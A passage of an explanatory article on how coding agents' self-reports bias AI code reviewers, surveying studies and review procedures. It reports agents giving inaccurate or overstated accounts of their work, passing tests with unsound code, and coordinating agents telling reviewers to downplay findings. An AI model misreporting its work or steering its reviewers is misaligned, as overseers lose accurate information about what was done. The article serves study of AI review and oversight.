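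A preliminary test in the paper's appendix addresses that problem. Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style and left the rest of each conversation unchanged. The verdicts changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. This is good evidence that the words alone can change a verdict, since the work was the same in both versions and had failed in every case. The evidence would be stronger with a control in which Advani reworded the messages without adding confidence, because some verdicts might change after any edit.

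The paper also repeats the experiment with agents that leave no closing message, only a sequence of commands and a status of "success" or "fail". The best judge scored 0.54. This score is weak evidence about self-reports, or even about how well judges can tell whether a task was completed, because every task in the comparison had failed. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" each time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

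### Authors' accounts in peer review

Experiments on AI peer reviewers are also relevant, because a research paper is largely its authors' account of their own work. An early study, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024), compared model and human reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models' reviews were 4.5 times as consistent as the human reviews with the limitations that authors had disclosed. In one paper on training language models, the authors acknowledged that they had mostly used fixed settings and could not fully explain why their method worked. The model's review listed both as weaknesses.

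Ye and colleagues warn that authors could exploit this by confessing to trivial flaws, so that the reviewer repeats them and overlooks serious ones. The same could happen in code review if an implementer mentions a minor gap in its tests. But the figure of 4.5 doesn't show that the models missed anything as a result. Human reviewers may leave out a limitation because the authors have already conceded it. To test whether the disclosure directs a model's attention, researchers would have to give the model the same papers with and without it, and count the other flaws the model finds.

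A later study, *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), cites the finding about limitations but does not test it again. It reports that AI reviewers kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that discussed risk, fairness and similar topics, even after several revisions, although human judges considered those papers valuable. If code reviewers respond in the same way, an implementer that describes its doubts honestly could receive a worse verdict than one that leaves them out.

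Li and colleagues also had a model write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ones. The AI reviewers preferred the model-written paper in 66% of the pairs and the human-written paper in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference. The model had predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, which would have taken too long. The reviewers could not have discovered this from the text, which was well written.

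The clearest null result on author prestige comes from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, in which two models reviewed papers with the authors' names hidden, with prestigious affiliations, or with obscure ones. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and the other's were just as close. The affiliations also had no significant effect on how many planted errors the models found. Ye and colleagues had found that famous authors received more favourable reviews, so the effect of prestige may depend on the model or on how the experimenter presents the authors.

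A reviewer that ignores affiliations can still miss most errors. With an ordinary prompt, the two models found only 12.1% of the planted errors. Telling them to check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. A review counted as finding an error only if it identified both the right place and the right problem, so the increase does not just reflect more complaints. The researchers did not test the instruction on papers without planted errors, so its drawbacks are unknown.

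### Single verdicts and reviewers with tools

Most of these judges could only read what they were given. Many AI code reviewers can also open files and run tests, which should in principle make them less dependent on anyone's account. The table sorts the main experiments by how closely the text given to the reviewer resembled a self-report and whether the reviewer could check it.

| Experiment | Text that varied | How close to an implementer's self-report | Could the reviewer run checks? |
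|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | The agent's closing message, removed or rewritten | A real self-report, addressed to a customer | No |
| *cross-agent-review* | Statements of the implementer's confidence | Very close, though invented | Perhaps, but the results record only findings |
| Moon and colleagues | The comment "correct code" | A self-assessment of two words | No |
| Shahriar and colleagues | An earlier check, the author or the task | The statement about passed checks is similar, but does not come from the implementer | No |
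| Brown and colleagues | A false note from a supposed expert | A similar claim from a more trustworthy source | Yes |

Experiments on judges that give a single verdict agree fairly well. A short statement that the work is good can make these judges more lenient, by an amount that varies greatly between models. Where the judges could tell good work from bad well enough for a decline to be detectable, as in the experiment with the comment "correct code", they kept that ability and only changed their threshold for accepting work.

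The evidence on reviewers with tools comes mainly from Brown and colleagues. Although their judges had tools, a false expert note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, as the task required, but still failed the agent because the note said an expert had found the work incomplete.

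That case is typical of how the stronger judges went wrong. In 67% of the harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated much as it had without the note and reached the right conclusion, but then abandoned it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence that supported the note. A team therefore can't assume that a reviewer's verdict follows from its tests, even when the reviewer ran all the right ones.

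Another difference is that the open-weight judges made fewer harmful changes when they investigated longer, while the Claude judges made more. Neither pattern shows the effect of extra checking, because difficult cases take longer to investigate and may also make a judge more willing to defer.

Some findings suggest that an implementer's self-report would have less influence than the note did. The note had the most effect when it came from a domain expert and the least when it came from another AI judge, and an implementer has an obvious interest in approval. A tentative remark whose supposed author admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts, which is about as many as chance alone would change in a judge that is right 80% of the time.

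The effect also depends on whether the note claims success or failure. On four of the five types of task, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. On the fifth, SWE-Bench-Verified, in which agents fix reported bugs in real software, the judges were more easily persuaded to approve bad work than to reject good work. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the agents' records already contained passing tests, which made it hard to convince a judge that the work had failed. In the pagination case, too, a true statement about the tests supports a false one about the bug.

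An instruction to distrust earlier verdicts worked better here than the similar instruction did for judges without tools. With the instruction, the note overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but also corrected 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. About a third of the corrections across the study happened because the note led the judge to make a check it had skipped. The researchers knew what kind of note to expect when they wrote the instruction, so it would probably work less well against a text they had not anticipated.

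An implementer's real report could influence a reviewer less than an expert's note because of its source, or more because its details are specific and mostly true. None of these experiments compared how many defects a reviewer with tools missed, and how many false alarms it raised, with and without a report that an agent had actually written.

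## What a reviewer misses without the author's account

Hiding an agent's account keeps the agent's confidence from swaying a reviewer, but it can also hide the standard the work had to meet. Suppose the developer told the agent halfway through the pagination session that a link to a page that no longer exists should open the last page, because old customer-service emails contain such links. The agent forgets this and shows an empty page instead. Many websites do the same, so the code looks reasonable, and every test passes.

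Even a perfect reviewer would approve this part of the work if they saw only the change and the original request. More time or tests wouldn't help, because the fault is a departure from an agreement that isn't in the code.

### Faults that do not show in the work

Developers often complain about faults of this kind. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. In 38.33% of these, the agent had broken a constraint the developer had stated. In 26.95%, it had misread what the developer wanted, for example by building an endlessly scrolling list when "pagination" meant numbered pages. An episode could fall into more than one category.

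These are shares of complaints, not of all faults. Developers tend to object when an agent ignores an instruction, but may fix a small coding error themselves without mentioning it. Some constraints, such as not asking for confirmation, were about how the agent should work, and a code reviewer would not need to know them.

A reviewer can sometimes fill the gap from general knowledge. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and asked models to review them without a specification. Claude caught an off-by-one error in pagination in all five attempts, so a reviewer may need no help with the rounding error in the running example. But when the code broke a convention from a specialist field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. Four models each did five reviews of a function that broke a rule for coding medical diagnoses, and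 none of the 20 reviews caught the error.

In another function, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude called the swapped values the official rule in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the error every time. A reviewer that isn't given the requirement may therefore invent one and approve the code because it matches.

These tests were small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to make this point. In an early run, the functions' docstrings (the descriptions at the top of the code) accidentally included the conventions, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman removed them and started again. A team that strips every comment to blind a reviewer could delete requirements in the same way. However, if the implementer wrote the docstring, it could contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

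### The same reviewer with and without the conversation

In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) measured how much a reviewer misses without access to the agreements behind a piece of work. The experiment used design documents, which describe software before anyone writes the code.

Google Research's *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026) describes a workflow in which a developer and an AI work out a design in one long chat, the elephant, which holds all the background and decisions. A new session with no memory, the goldfish, then reads the finished document. If the goldfish can't understand the plan from the document alone, the document needs more detail. This is a good test of clarity, but the goldfish may still endorse a bad plan that it understands perfectly.

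Farrag took 47 public design documents and had a model plant nine defects in each, three of each of these types:

- An omitted decision, where the document no longer contains something the developer had settled. One document still required event logging but had lost the decision to switch off disk writes during tests.
- A conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation. In the same document, chat commands expired after five minutes, although the developer had asked for 60 seconds.
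- A defect visible in the document itself, such as a claim that the system emits ten events above a list of twelve.

A separate model session wrote a drafting conversation of about 2,000 words for each document. Each decision that the planted defects violated appeared once in the conversation, among seven or eight other agreements that the document followed. Claude Opus reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it, always in a fresh session. Every review used the same request, which named the kinds of defect to look for.

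| Type of defect | Detected with the conversation | Detected from the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 401 of 423 (94.8%) | 264 of 423 (62.4%) |
| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 416 of 423 (98.3%) | 1 of 423 (0.2%) |
| Visible in the document | 370 of 423 (87.5%) | 374 of 423 (88.4%) |

The 0.2% results from the design, because Farrag tested each of these conflicts before the experiment on reviewers who had only the document, and rejected any that they flagged. The figure confirms that the selection worked, but it doesn't measure how many real conflicts a reviewer would miss. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that the reviewer could find one relevant sentence in a conversation and apply it.

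Farrag did not filter the omitted decisions in this way, so the 32-point gap is a real finding about these documents. Document-only reviews still caught most omissions because a reader can often tell that a decision is missing. For example, someone reading about event logging may ask how the tests avoid writing to disk, even without knowing that the developer had already answered the question.

Repeating the review did little for the omissions that left no such hole. Farrag took the omissions that the document-only reviewer had missed in two of its runs and checked the remaining run, which caught 11 of 140. The corresponding reviews with the conversation caught 121. A more elaborate process didn't help either. Google's own plugin, which reviews a document in five stages, took five times as long as a single document-only review and caught 53.9% of the omitted decisions and 79.4% of the visible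 defects. Together, one plugin report and three single reviews of each document still missed 34 of the 141 omissions.

The conversation also helped when it was longer. For 15 of the documents, Farrag extended it to about 10,000 words, and the reviewer still caught 91.9% of the omissions.

Real conversations would probably help reviewers less than the scripted ones, which stated each decision clearly. Developers change their minds and leave some things implied, so a reviewer who reads an early instruction and misses its reversal could reject correct work. The study used models to judge whether each review had found each planted defect. The models did well on planted and sham findings, but the study had no independent human labels to check their judgements on the real reviews.

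Farrag examined the documentation of seven tools with a review step and found that four prescribe a fresh session, but only two explicitly list the original requirements among the reviewer's inputs.

### What the visible defects show about bias

The near-identical results for visible defects suggest that an account of how the work came about does not always make a reviewer worse. The reviewer read a long conversation in which somebody developed and agreed the design, and caught almost the same share of contradictions and wrong facts as without it. Farrag had set a margin of 15 percentage points in advance for calling the two conditions equivalent, but the loss from reading the conversation was probably no more than about 4.5 points.

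When Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to programs, the smallest threshold shift among their four judges was a 0.33 increase in c. If the conversation had caused the same shift here, with no change in discrimination, detection of visible defects would have fallen from 88.4% to about 81%, well outside the bound above.

However, a drafting conversation records what the developer wanted and decided. Unlike a self-report, it needn't contain any claim that the finished document is right, and this is the difference that matters most for narrative anchoring. Farrag's reviewers never read a claim like "Fixed, all tests pass".

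The prompt also presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. This could have made the reviewer more protective of the design, or more determined to enforce agreements it took to be its own. The experiment didn't test how a reviewer responds to another agent's account. The request listed the kinds of defect to look for, which may have kept the reviewer alert. It also asked for findings, and every document contained defects, so the results can't show whether the conversation would have changed the false-alarm rate or a decision to approve.

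Extra context can make a review worse even when it contains no praise. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measured how many of the human reviewers' comments eight models matched when they reviewed real pull requests. Given the change and a short summary, the models found between 15% and 31% of the issues. All eight did worse when they also received material about the surrounding code, and worse again when they received test signatures too. The decline was greatest for issues that depended on the surrounding code, which the extra material should have made easier to find.

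Kumar attributes this to diluted attention in long prompts. But the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Farrag's reviewer coped with far more text, so length alone seems an unlikely cause. Farrag's conversations stated the missing facts outright, while Kumar's models had to work out which parts of the code mattered, which may explain the difference.

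### Evidence that agents supply on request

Besides the agreement, an account can contain evidence about the work. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested the effect of requesting this evidence when assigning a task. Two Claude models carried out ten small tasks in a toy web service, such as restoring a limit on page size or merging duplicated pagination code. The agent received an ordinary request in 30 runs and a "delegation contract" in another 30. The contract also listed the files the agent could edit and required a report of the changed files, commands run, test results and any known limitations. Four more runs used a longer template.

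All 64 runs passed hidden tests. Three Claude reviewers then scored each run from the task, the change, the report and the result of the visible tests, without being told which instructions the agent had received. The contract raised their average score for sufficiency of evidence from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. The score rose in 22 of the 30 matched pairs and fell in none. Their decision scores hardly changed, going from 2.93 to 2.97 on a scale from 0 to 3.

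One interpretation is that the reviewers had better evidence. Of the contract's reports, 93% listed changed files with reasons, compared with 7% of the ordinary ones, and 80% stated known limitations, compared with 0%. In their notes, the reviewers credited these details, along with test counts from before and after the change.

Specific statements also give a reviewer more to check than a report that says only "Fixed". In one run with an ordinary request, the agent reported that all 29 tests now passed, including four that had previously failed, but only two had. Two of the three reviewers noticed the error and marked the evidence down, although the code was correct.

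Alternatively, the reviewers may have given higher marks to better writing. The average report grew from 769 to 1,661 characters, while the work was correct in both conditions. Reviewers and agents came from the same model family and may share a preference for tidy sections. Presentation can sway AI reviewers, as when they preferred model-written papers whose results the model had only predicted.

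Schmalbach's data can't separate these readings. Little can be concluded from the stable decisions because the average without a contract was already 2.93 out of 3, which left almost no room for improvement. The contract also led agents to write more tests, which accounted for most of a 45% increase in patch size and may explain some of the higher score. A researcher would have to include defective work to find out whether the required sections give reviewers useful evidence that helps them reject it, or only reassure them more elaborately, so that they accept more of it.

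The study establishes that agents rarely volunteer such information and nearly always provide it when asked. No agent in the 60 main runs wrote a section on remaining risks, but all four did when the longer template required one. The contract increased token use by 13% and time by 38%.

### Four kinds of statement in a report

Farrag's reviewer benefited from knowing what the developer had decided, and Schmalbach's reviewers could check specific facts against the change. Neither benefit depended on the implementer's opinion that the work was good. A team can therefore sort a report's statements into four kinds, based on who has the authority to make them and what a reviewer can do with them.

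The reviewer judges the work against the task and agreed requirements, which are what the developer asked for, including decisions made during the session. Only the developer can settle what they are, so the reviewer needs the developer's own words.

The implementer is the best source for the intent behind a particular change, meaning what they were trying to achieve and why. A statement of intent can explain a puzzling line, and the reviewer can compare it with both the task and the code.

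Checkable evidence is what the implementer did and observed, such as a command and its output. The reviewer can verify it if they have the log or can run the command again.

Self-assessment is the judgement that the reviewer has to reach independently. It gives the reviewer nothing to inspect, even when it carries some information.

Software can separate some of this material. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta in which one model infers the purpose of a change from sources such as the developer's conversation with the agent and linked task documents, without seeing the code. Another model describes what the code does, without access to the author's summary, the test plan or the agent's record. A third compares the two descriptions and scores how far the code has drifted from the purpose. Scores were grouped into five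 bands. On 118 changes, the system's score fell in the same band as a human's 64.4% of the time, and most of the other scores were one band away.

In the pagination case, this comparison could expose the empty page, because the developer's message and the description of the code would not match. It might not expose the rounding error, which is a mistake in carrying out the plan. The separation is also incomplete, because the first model reads the agent's replies and the author's summary, so "Fixed, all tests pass" can still influence its account of the purpose.

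The four kinds are easier to recognise in an actual report. Suppose the agent in the running example had written this one:

| Line of the report | Kind | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "You asked me to stop orders repeating from one page to the next." | Task | Replace it with the developer's message |
| "As agreed, a link to a page that no longer exists shows an empty page." | Agreed requirement, stated wrongly | Check the conversation, where the developer asked for the last page |
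| "I rewrote the page count so that the list needs one database query fewer." | Intent | Ask whether the developer wanted this, and check that the count is still right |
| "I ran the 12 existing tests and they all pass." | Checkable evidence | Read the log or run the tests again |
| "Every test uses a customer with 40 orders." | Checkable evidence | Confirm it in the test file, then try 45 |
| "I have not tested any other number of orders." | Checkable evidence | Check the log, then run the missing test |
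| "The bug is fixed for all customers, and the change is ready to merge." | Self-assessment | Nothing, except test whether it is true |

The second line is the most dangerous because it is the implementer's mistaken memory of the agreement but looks like the information that Farrag's reviewer needed. Tang and colleagues found that in 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate self-report, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically by claiming to have met a condition that it had not met. A reviewer who receives the implementer's version of the requirements without the original could approve the fault because the report and the code agree.

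A single line in an agent's account can mix intent with self-assessment, as a commit message can. If the agent had written "I rewrote the page count so that the last page always appears", the reviewer should test whether the code achieves that purpose. Rounding the page count down conflicts with it, because a partly filled last page would be dropped, so in this case the stated intent would help the reviewer find the bug.

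The line about the 12 tests counts as evidence only if the reviewer has a log of them or can run them. Anthropic's *The reviewer*, a help page for a verification step built into Claude, describes a reviewer that compares Claude's claims with the record of what ran. Among other things, it looks for results that Claude reports as computed when nothing ran. Removing the implementer's claims would leave such a reviewer with less to check.

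The admission about untested order counts is harder to classify. Like a self-assessment, it concerns the quality of the work, but the reviewer can confirm it from the log and act on it immediately. It also leads directly to the missing last page. A reviewer who received this line but not the final line would know what to try next and would not have been assured that trying it was unnecessary.

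## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and when

A team can withhold the implementer's judgement of its own work, show it later, check it, or show it with a warning. It can also make the reviewer run the work, or use a fresh session or another company's model for the review. Teams can combine most of these procedures, but researchers have tested only some of them.

### Withhold the self-assessment and keep the requirements

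Here the reviewer receives the developer's own messages, the change and the raw logs. In the pagination case, it would learn that every test uses a customer with 40 orders and that links to missing pages should open the last page. It would not see the claim that the bug is fixed for all customers.

If the implementer's account is hidden, the reviewer doesn't have to resist its influence. This matters because telling models to ignore everything except the code did not solve the problem in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. Direct evidence of a benefit is mixed. Hiding such text restored most of the lost detections in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study but hardly helped Advani's judges.

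The main danger in limiting what the reviewer sees is removing too much. Superpowers is a set of instructions that makes coding agents plan, build and review software in separate steps. A coordinating agent gives each task to a new subagent and passes the result to a reviewer. Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers 6* (2026), a blog post by the project's developer, Jesse Vincent, describes five reviewers who received the change without the task. They still gave confident verdicts on whether the work met its specification, using the project's general rules as the specification. None pointed out that the task was missing.

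The finding is based on only five reviews and an agent's report of its own work. Vincent had Anthropic's model Fable run 25 experiments and quoted its summary, in which Fable reported making and correcting three measurement errors. But the failure is plausible, because one of Zietsman's reviewers also invented a requirement and approved code that matched it.

Software can guard against this by refusing to start a review when the requirements are missing. Superpowers already has a similar check for the change itself. Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's release notes, reports that the script that prepares a change now rejects an empty one, so an agent that saved its work to the wrong branch can't get a clean review for an empty change. Reviewers can also answer that they cannot verify a requirement from the change, and they list anything they declined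 to judge.

The self-assessment can get back into the reviewer's prompt through a field that looks neutral. GitCode's *Code Quality Reviewer Prompt Template* reproduces a design for one of the Superpowers review prompts. The template includes the text of the requirements, but takes its short task description from the implementer's report. In the pagination case, that description could easily be "Fixed the pagination bug".

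### Take a verdict first, then show the report

A reviewer can write down its findings and verdict before it sees the self-report, then read the report and explain any changes. The team gets a blinded verdict without losing the information in the report. The team also gets a record of how often verdicts change after the reviewer reads the report, although some verdicts would change on any second reading.

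This procedure could create a different anchor, because a reviewer that has already given a verdict may not revise it enough when it learns something new. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, where 108 computer science researchers each reviewed the same invented paper. The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw only the first frame, where the score reached 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their review scores, the experimenter told them that the animation had failed to load, showed them the working version and invited them to revise their scores.

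The experimenters used a supposed technical fault because, if the authors had appeared to make a mistake and then correct it, reviewers might have kept their scores low to penalise them, which would have looked like anchoring. They also told participants that the study was about new types of media in papers, so that nobody would guess its real purpose.

| Score | Control group | Before seeing the animation | After revising |
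|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 6.04 | 5.52 | 5.91 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 2.35 | 1.91 | 2.39 |

Revising closed about three quarters of the gap in overall scores and all of the gap in scores for the paper's evaluation. A randomly chosen control reviewer had a 50% chance of giving a higher overall score than a randomly chosen reviewer who had revised, counting ties as half, so there was no sign of anchoring.

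However, the 95% interval for that chance ran from 40% to 61%. That range includes the 59% from before the revision, so the trial can't rule out strong anchoring in the overall score. The evaluation scores are better evidence that reviewers updated. For those scores, the chance fell from 64% to 49%, and the upper end of the interval was 59%, still below the original 64%.

The new information was also unusually easy to accept because it was a clear numerical result and didn't require anyone to admit a mistake. An implementer's report, by contrast, is an argument from a party that wants approval. Liu and colleagues note that reviewers changed their scores in only 9.8% of reviews at one large AI conference after the authors replied, but we can't tell from such figures whether the reviewers were stubborn or the replies were weak.

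AI reviewers may have the opposite problem and give up a correct verdict too easily. When Kim and Khashabi showed models a follow-up message that merely asserted another answer, the models usually switched, even from correct answers. A reviewer that has found the missing last page might withdraw the finding after reading "The bug is fixed for all customers."

The team should therefore keep the first verdict on record and accept a withdrawal only if the reviewer cites something it can inspect, such as a line of code, a log entry or a message from the developer. To find out whether reviewers keep to their first verdicts after seeing the report, the team can copy the trial's comparison. One group of reviewers gives a verdict and then sees the report, another sees the report from the start, and the team compares their final verdicts on the same changes.

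### Check the report claim by claim

A team can also have a model break the report into separate claims and compare each with the record of the work, instead of hiding the report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and everything the agent did beforehand, lists the checkable claims, and judges each one faithful or unfaithful, giving a reason and an excerpt from the record. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found, such as overstated success. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

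The researchers tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple question. Macro-F1 scores faithful and unfaithful claims separately, combining how many of each kind the method finds with how often its labels are right, and then averages the two scores. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, against 60% for the simple question, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, against 79%. These rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 60 unfaithful claims and the simple question missed nearly 200.

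In one of the reports, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the simple question did not reveal. In another, the agent said that installing a project's packages had created a file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, even though it had been absent before and installation normally creates it.

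The scores may overstate the detector's performance because the same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector. The team acknowledges that its labels may share the detector's errors. Nobody has tested whether the detector's results help a reviewer make better decisions.

Yang and colleagues also propose a question for each kind of claim. The right-hand column applies their questions to the pagination case.

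| Claim | What to ask | What the reviewer would find |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed" | Which required outcome has the agent established, and under which conditions? | Only the behaviour for 40 orders |
| "All tests pass" | What does the record actually show? | A complete log in which every test passes |
| The test log belongs to this change | Did the tests run on this version? | Yes, if the agent ran them after its last edit |
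| "The repeats came from the starting position" | What supports this explanation? | They stopped when the agent corrected that line |

The question about versions is easy to forget. In one recorded session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

This procedure checks only the report, so an implementer that accurately describes a bad change will pass. "Fixed, all tests pass" doesn't mention links to missing pages, and a reviewer that checks only those claims could overlook the empty page. The reviewer should examine the change before seeing the list of claims, because the list can steer its attention just as the original report could.

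Anthropic's built-in reviewer for Claude partly avoids this problem because it reads the approved plan and saved files as well as Claude's responses and the execution record. Automatic review is on by default for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, but Pro users have to enable it for each session.

Scoring implementers' reports could also teach them to claim as little as possible. Yang and colleagues suggest testing an evaluator with an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same work. The evaluator should give the work the same mark each time, but give the accurate report the highest mark for reporting.

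### Make the reviewer run the work

A reviewer that runs the code on a customer with 45 orders doesn't need to decide whether to believe the implementer. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that running code protects a judge from reading it too generously. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5 with tools, scored coding agents' work partly by reading it and partly by executing it. In one comparison the judge worked either with the official solution or "blind", by which the researchers mean without that solution, not without the implementer's self-report.

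Without the official solution, the average score for code fixes rose from 64.0% to 68.4%. When the agents had also set up the software and written the tests themselves, the average code score rose from 64.3% to 82.7%. Nearly all the inflation came from the reading scores, which rose by 0.17 points on average across the comparison, while the execution scores rose by 0.01.

The judge was most lenient with work that was mostly right. It also passed more incorrect fixes, 14.3% instead of 8.7%, although the automated tests that defined "incorrect" were sometimes wrong. The pagination change is also mostly right, so a reviewer that only reads it might well be lenient too.

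Running the code is an independent check only to the extent that the tests are independent. On complete tasks by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the code scored 90% when executed but 61% when read. Guan and colleagues attribute this pattern to agents writing code that passes the tests but isn't sound. In one task, an agent had to delete users' profile pictures in several situations, and its tests didn't cover account deletion. The judge wrote the missing test and found three files left behind.

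A reviewer with tools won't always run the code. The judge ran tests in 45.7% of the complete tasks and wrote its own evaluation scripts in 34.6%. A team that relies on execution has to check the command log and, if necessary, name the tests it expects the reviewer to run.

A reviewer can check the tests by deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether they fail. In the pagination case, the reviewer could switch the page count from rounding down to rounding up and rerun the tests. They would pass both times, which proves that they can't detect the fault. Guan and colleagues' judge used a version of this check in 4.8% of complete tasks, undoing the agent's change to see whether the new tests would fail.

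According to the Superpowers release notes, when a task named one test file, agents ran only that file in 11 of 12 trials, so "all tests pass" may refer to only a small part of the project's tests. The notes also warn that reviewers can damage the work they are checking. One reviewer switched the project to an older version, and the implementer's later commits ended up detached from the branch. Superpowers then forbade reviewers to alter the working files, but a disposable copy would let them experiment safely.

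Running the work takes time and can make a reviewer too strict, as it did when Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases. A reviewer can also run the right checks and still defer to someone else's conclusion, as the stronger judges in Brown and colleagues' study often did.

### Tell the reviewer to distrust the report

This adds the least overhead, since it needs only an extra sentence or two in the prompt. The reviewer still sees the whole report, including its useful details. Superpowers has used this procedure in several forms.

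Massively Parallel Procrastination's *superpowers 4* (2025) announced two reviewers for each task, one to compare the work with the plan and another to judge its quality. Documentation for this older arrangement, hosted by Mintlify, includes an invented example in which an implementer reports "8/8 tests passing" and "All good". The first reviewer then finds that the implementer left out a progress report and added an option nobody had requested. The documentation also forbids the controller from accepting the implementer's own review as a substitute.

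Version 6, from June 2026, merged the two reviewers into one that returns both verdicts, because this was faster and cheaper. It also told the reviewer to be sceptical of implementers' rationales. According to Releasebot, a remark such as "I left this unabstracted on purpose" no longer persuades a reviewer to drop a real finding. The notes give no detection or false-alarm rates for this instruction, so its effect is unknown. Version 6.4.1 added a rule that when the specification doesn't mention a behaviour, the reviewer should judge it by what a reasonable user would expect.

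It makes sense to direct the scepticism at rationales, because a reviewer that distrusts the whole account can discard test logs and admitted gaps, which it should still use. Brown and colleagues' warning about earlier verdicts protected most of the correct verdicts that the false note would have overturned, but it also prevented many useful corrections. A warning also works only if the reviewer can follow it, so it is safer to use one in addition to withholding the self-assessment than instead of it.

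### Use a fresh session or another company's model

A fresh session removes the implementer's transcript, and a model from another company may be less inclined to favour work that resembles its own. Neither change removes the self-report. A new model may also be easier to sway than the old one, because models responded very differently to the same labels in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. A team should choose its reviewer by testing candidates on its own changes, since the company that made a model is a poor guide to how the model responds to a report.

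Fresh reviewers can also slow the work without improving it. Superpowers once sent every plan to a new agent for review. NewReleases' *github obra/superpowers v5.0.6*, a copy of an earlier release note, reports that this doubled the time needed, adding about 25 minutes. The developers tried five versions, five times each, and the plans scored the same with and without the review. They replaced the review with a checklist that the planning agent applies to its own work.

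That result concerns plans, and identical scores could mean the scoring was too coarse to show a difference. Version 7.0.0 brought back a fresh reader for a different job, which is to read a design as the person who will have to build it and list the questions that person would still need to ask. A reader that hasn't seen the earlier conversation is well placed to notice missing information, even if it is no better at grading the plan.

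Nous Research's *devops sdlc review*, a guide for its Hermes agent, recommends changing the review method each round. In one round, the reviewer does a "cold read" of the work to find problems it would have excused after reading the implementer's account. In another, it runs the code to see whether the claims hold, and in a third, it compares the work with the agreed requirements. The guide offers no measurements, but the idea is sensible because each method can reveal faults that the others miss.

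### How the separation wears away

A team may start with a blinded reviewer and lose the blinding later. This usually happens through the agent that coordinates the work, because it reads the implementer's reports and also writes the reviewer's instructions.

In real Superpowers runs, controllers told reviewers to skip a finding or to rate it "Minor at most", and the flaw reached the finished software. The reviewers had their own sessions and had not taken part in the work, but they still received the controller's conclusion. Version 6 bans such instructions. It also uses scripts to write the task and the change to files, so the controller doesn't have to paste them into its message. A script is more dependable than a ban, provided the controller can't add its own comments to what the reviewer receives.

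Old records are another source of leaks. Superpowers used to keep its progress notes in one folder for the whole project, and agents working on a new plan could mistake the previous plan's notes for their own. In tests, controllers recognised the foreign notes but spent 6 to 13 tool calls working out where they came from. A stale entry such as "pagination: done" could reach a reviewer in the same way. Version 6.2.0 gives each plan its own folder and deletes that folder after the final review.

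Repeated rounds also narrow the review. Since version 6.2.0, the reviewer that checks a repair looks only at the repair instead of rereading the whole task. This saves effort, but the reviewer can miss something the repair broke elsewhere. If the implementer and reviewer still disagree after five rounds, the controller decides, although it has followed the implementer's account throughout. At the end, the most capable model reviews all the work once, which may catch what the narrower reviews missed.

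A team can detect this kind of erosion by saving the exact prompt each reviewer receives and reading a sample every few weeks, because the written procedure shows only what the reviewer was supposed to see.

### When a stricter review does harm

Every procedure that makes a reviewer more suspicious can also make it reject good work. Adding reviewers has the same effect. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of defects and wrongly flag 30% of sound changes, and the team sends back anything either of them flags. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 96% of defects but also flag 51% of sound changes. Models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain in detection would probably be smaller.

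Some apparent false alarms are matters of judgement. In one of Guan and colleagues' cases, the judge without the official solution gave a working fix one point out of four because the agent had left unresolved merge conflicts in a test file, a problem the researchers call cosmetic. Many maintainers would send the change back for it, though they wouldn't call the fix wrong. In the pagination case, a reviewer that goes by what a reasonable user would expect should insist that all 45 orders appear, but it could fairly accept an empty page for a missing link unless it knew what the developer had asked for.

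False alarms take time to dismiss, and they can lead to new faults if an agent acts on them, because an implementer told to repair correct code will usually change something. The reviewer should therefore have to supply a failing test or a specific input before the implementer edits anything. A complaint that "the pagination logic could be more robust" is not enough, because it doesn't identify a fault and the implementer could break working code while trying to address it.

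### A worked choice for 1,000 changes

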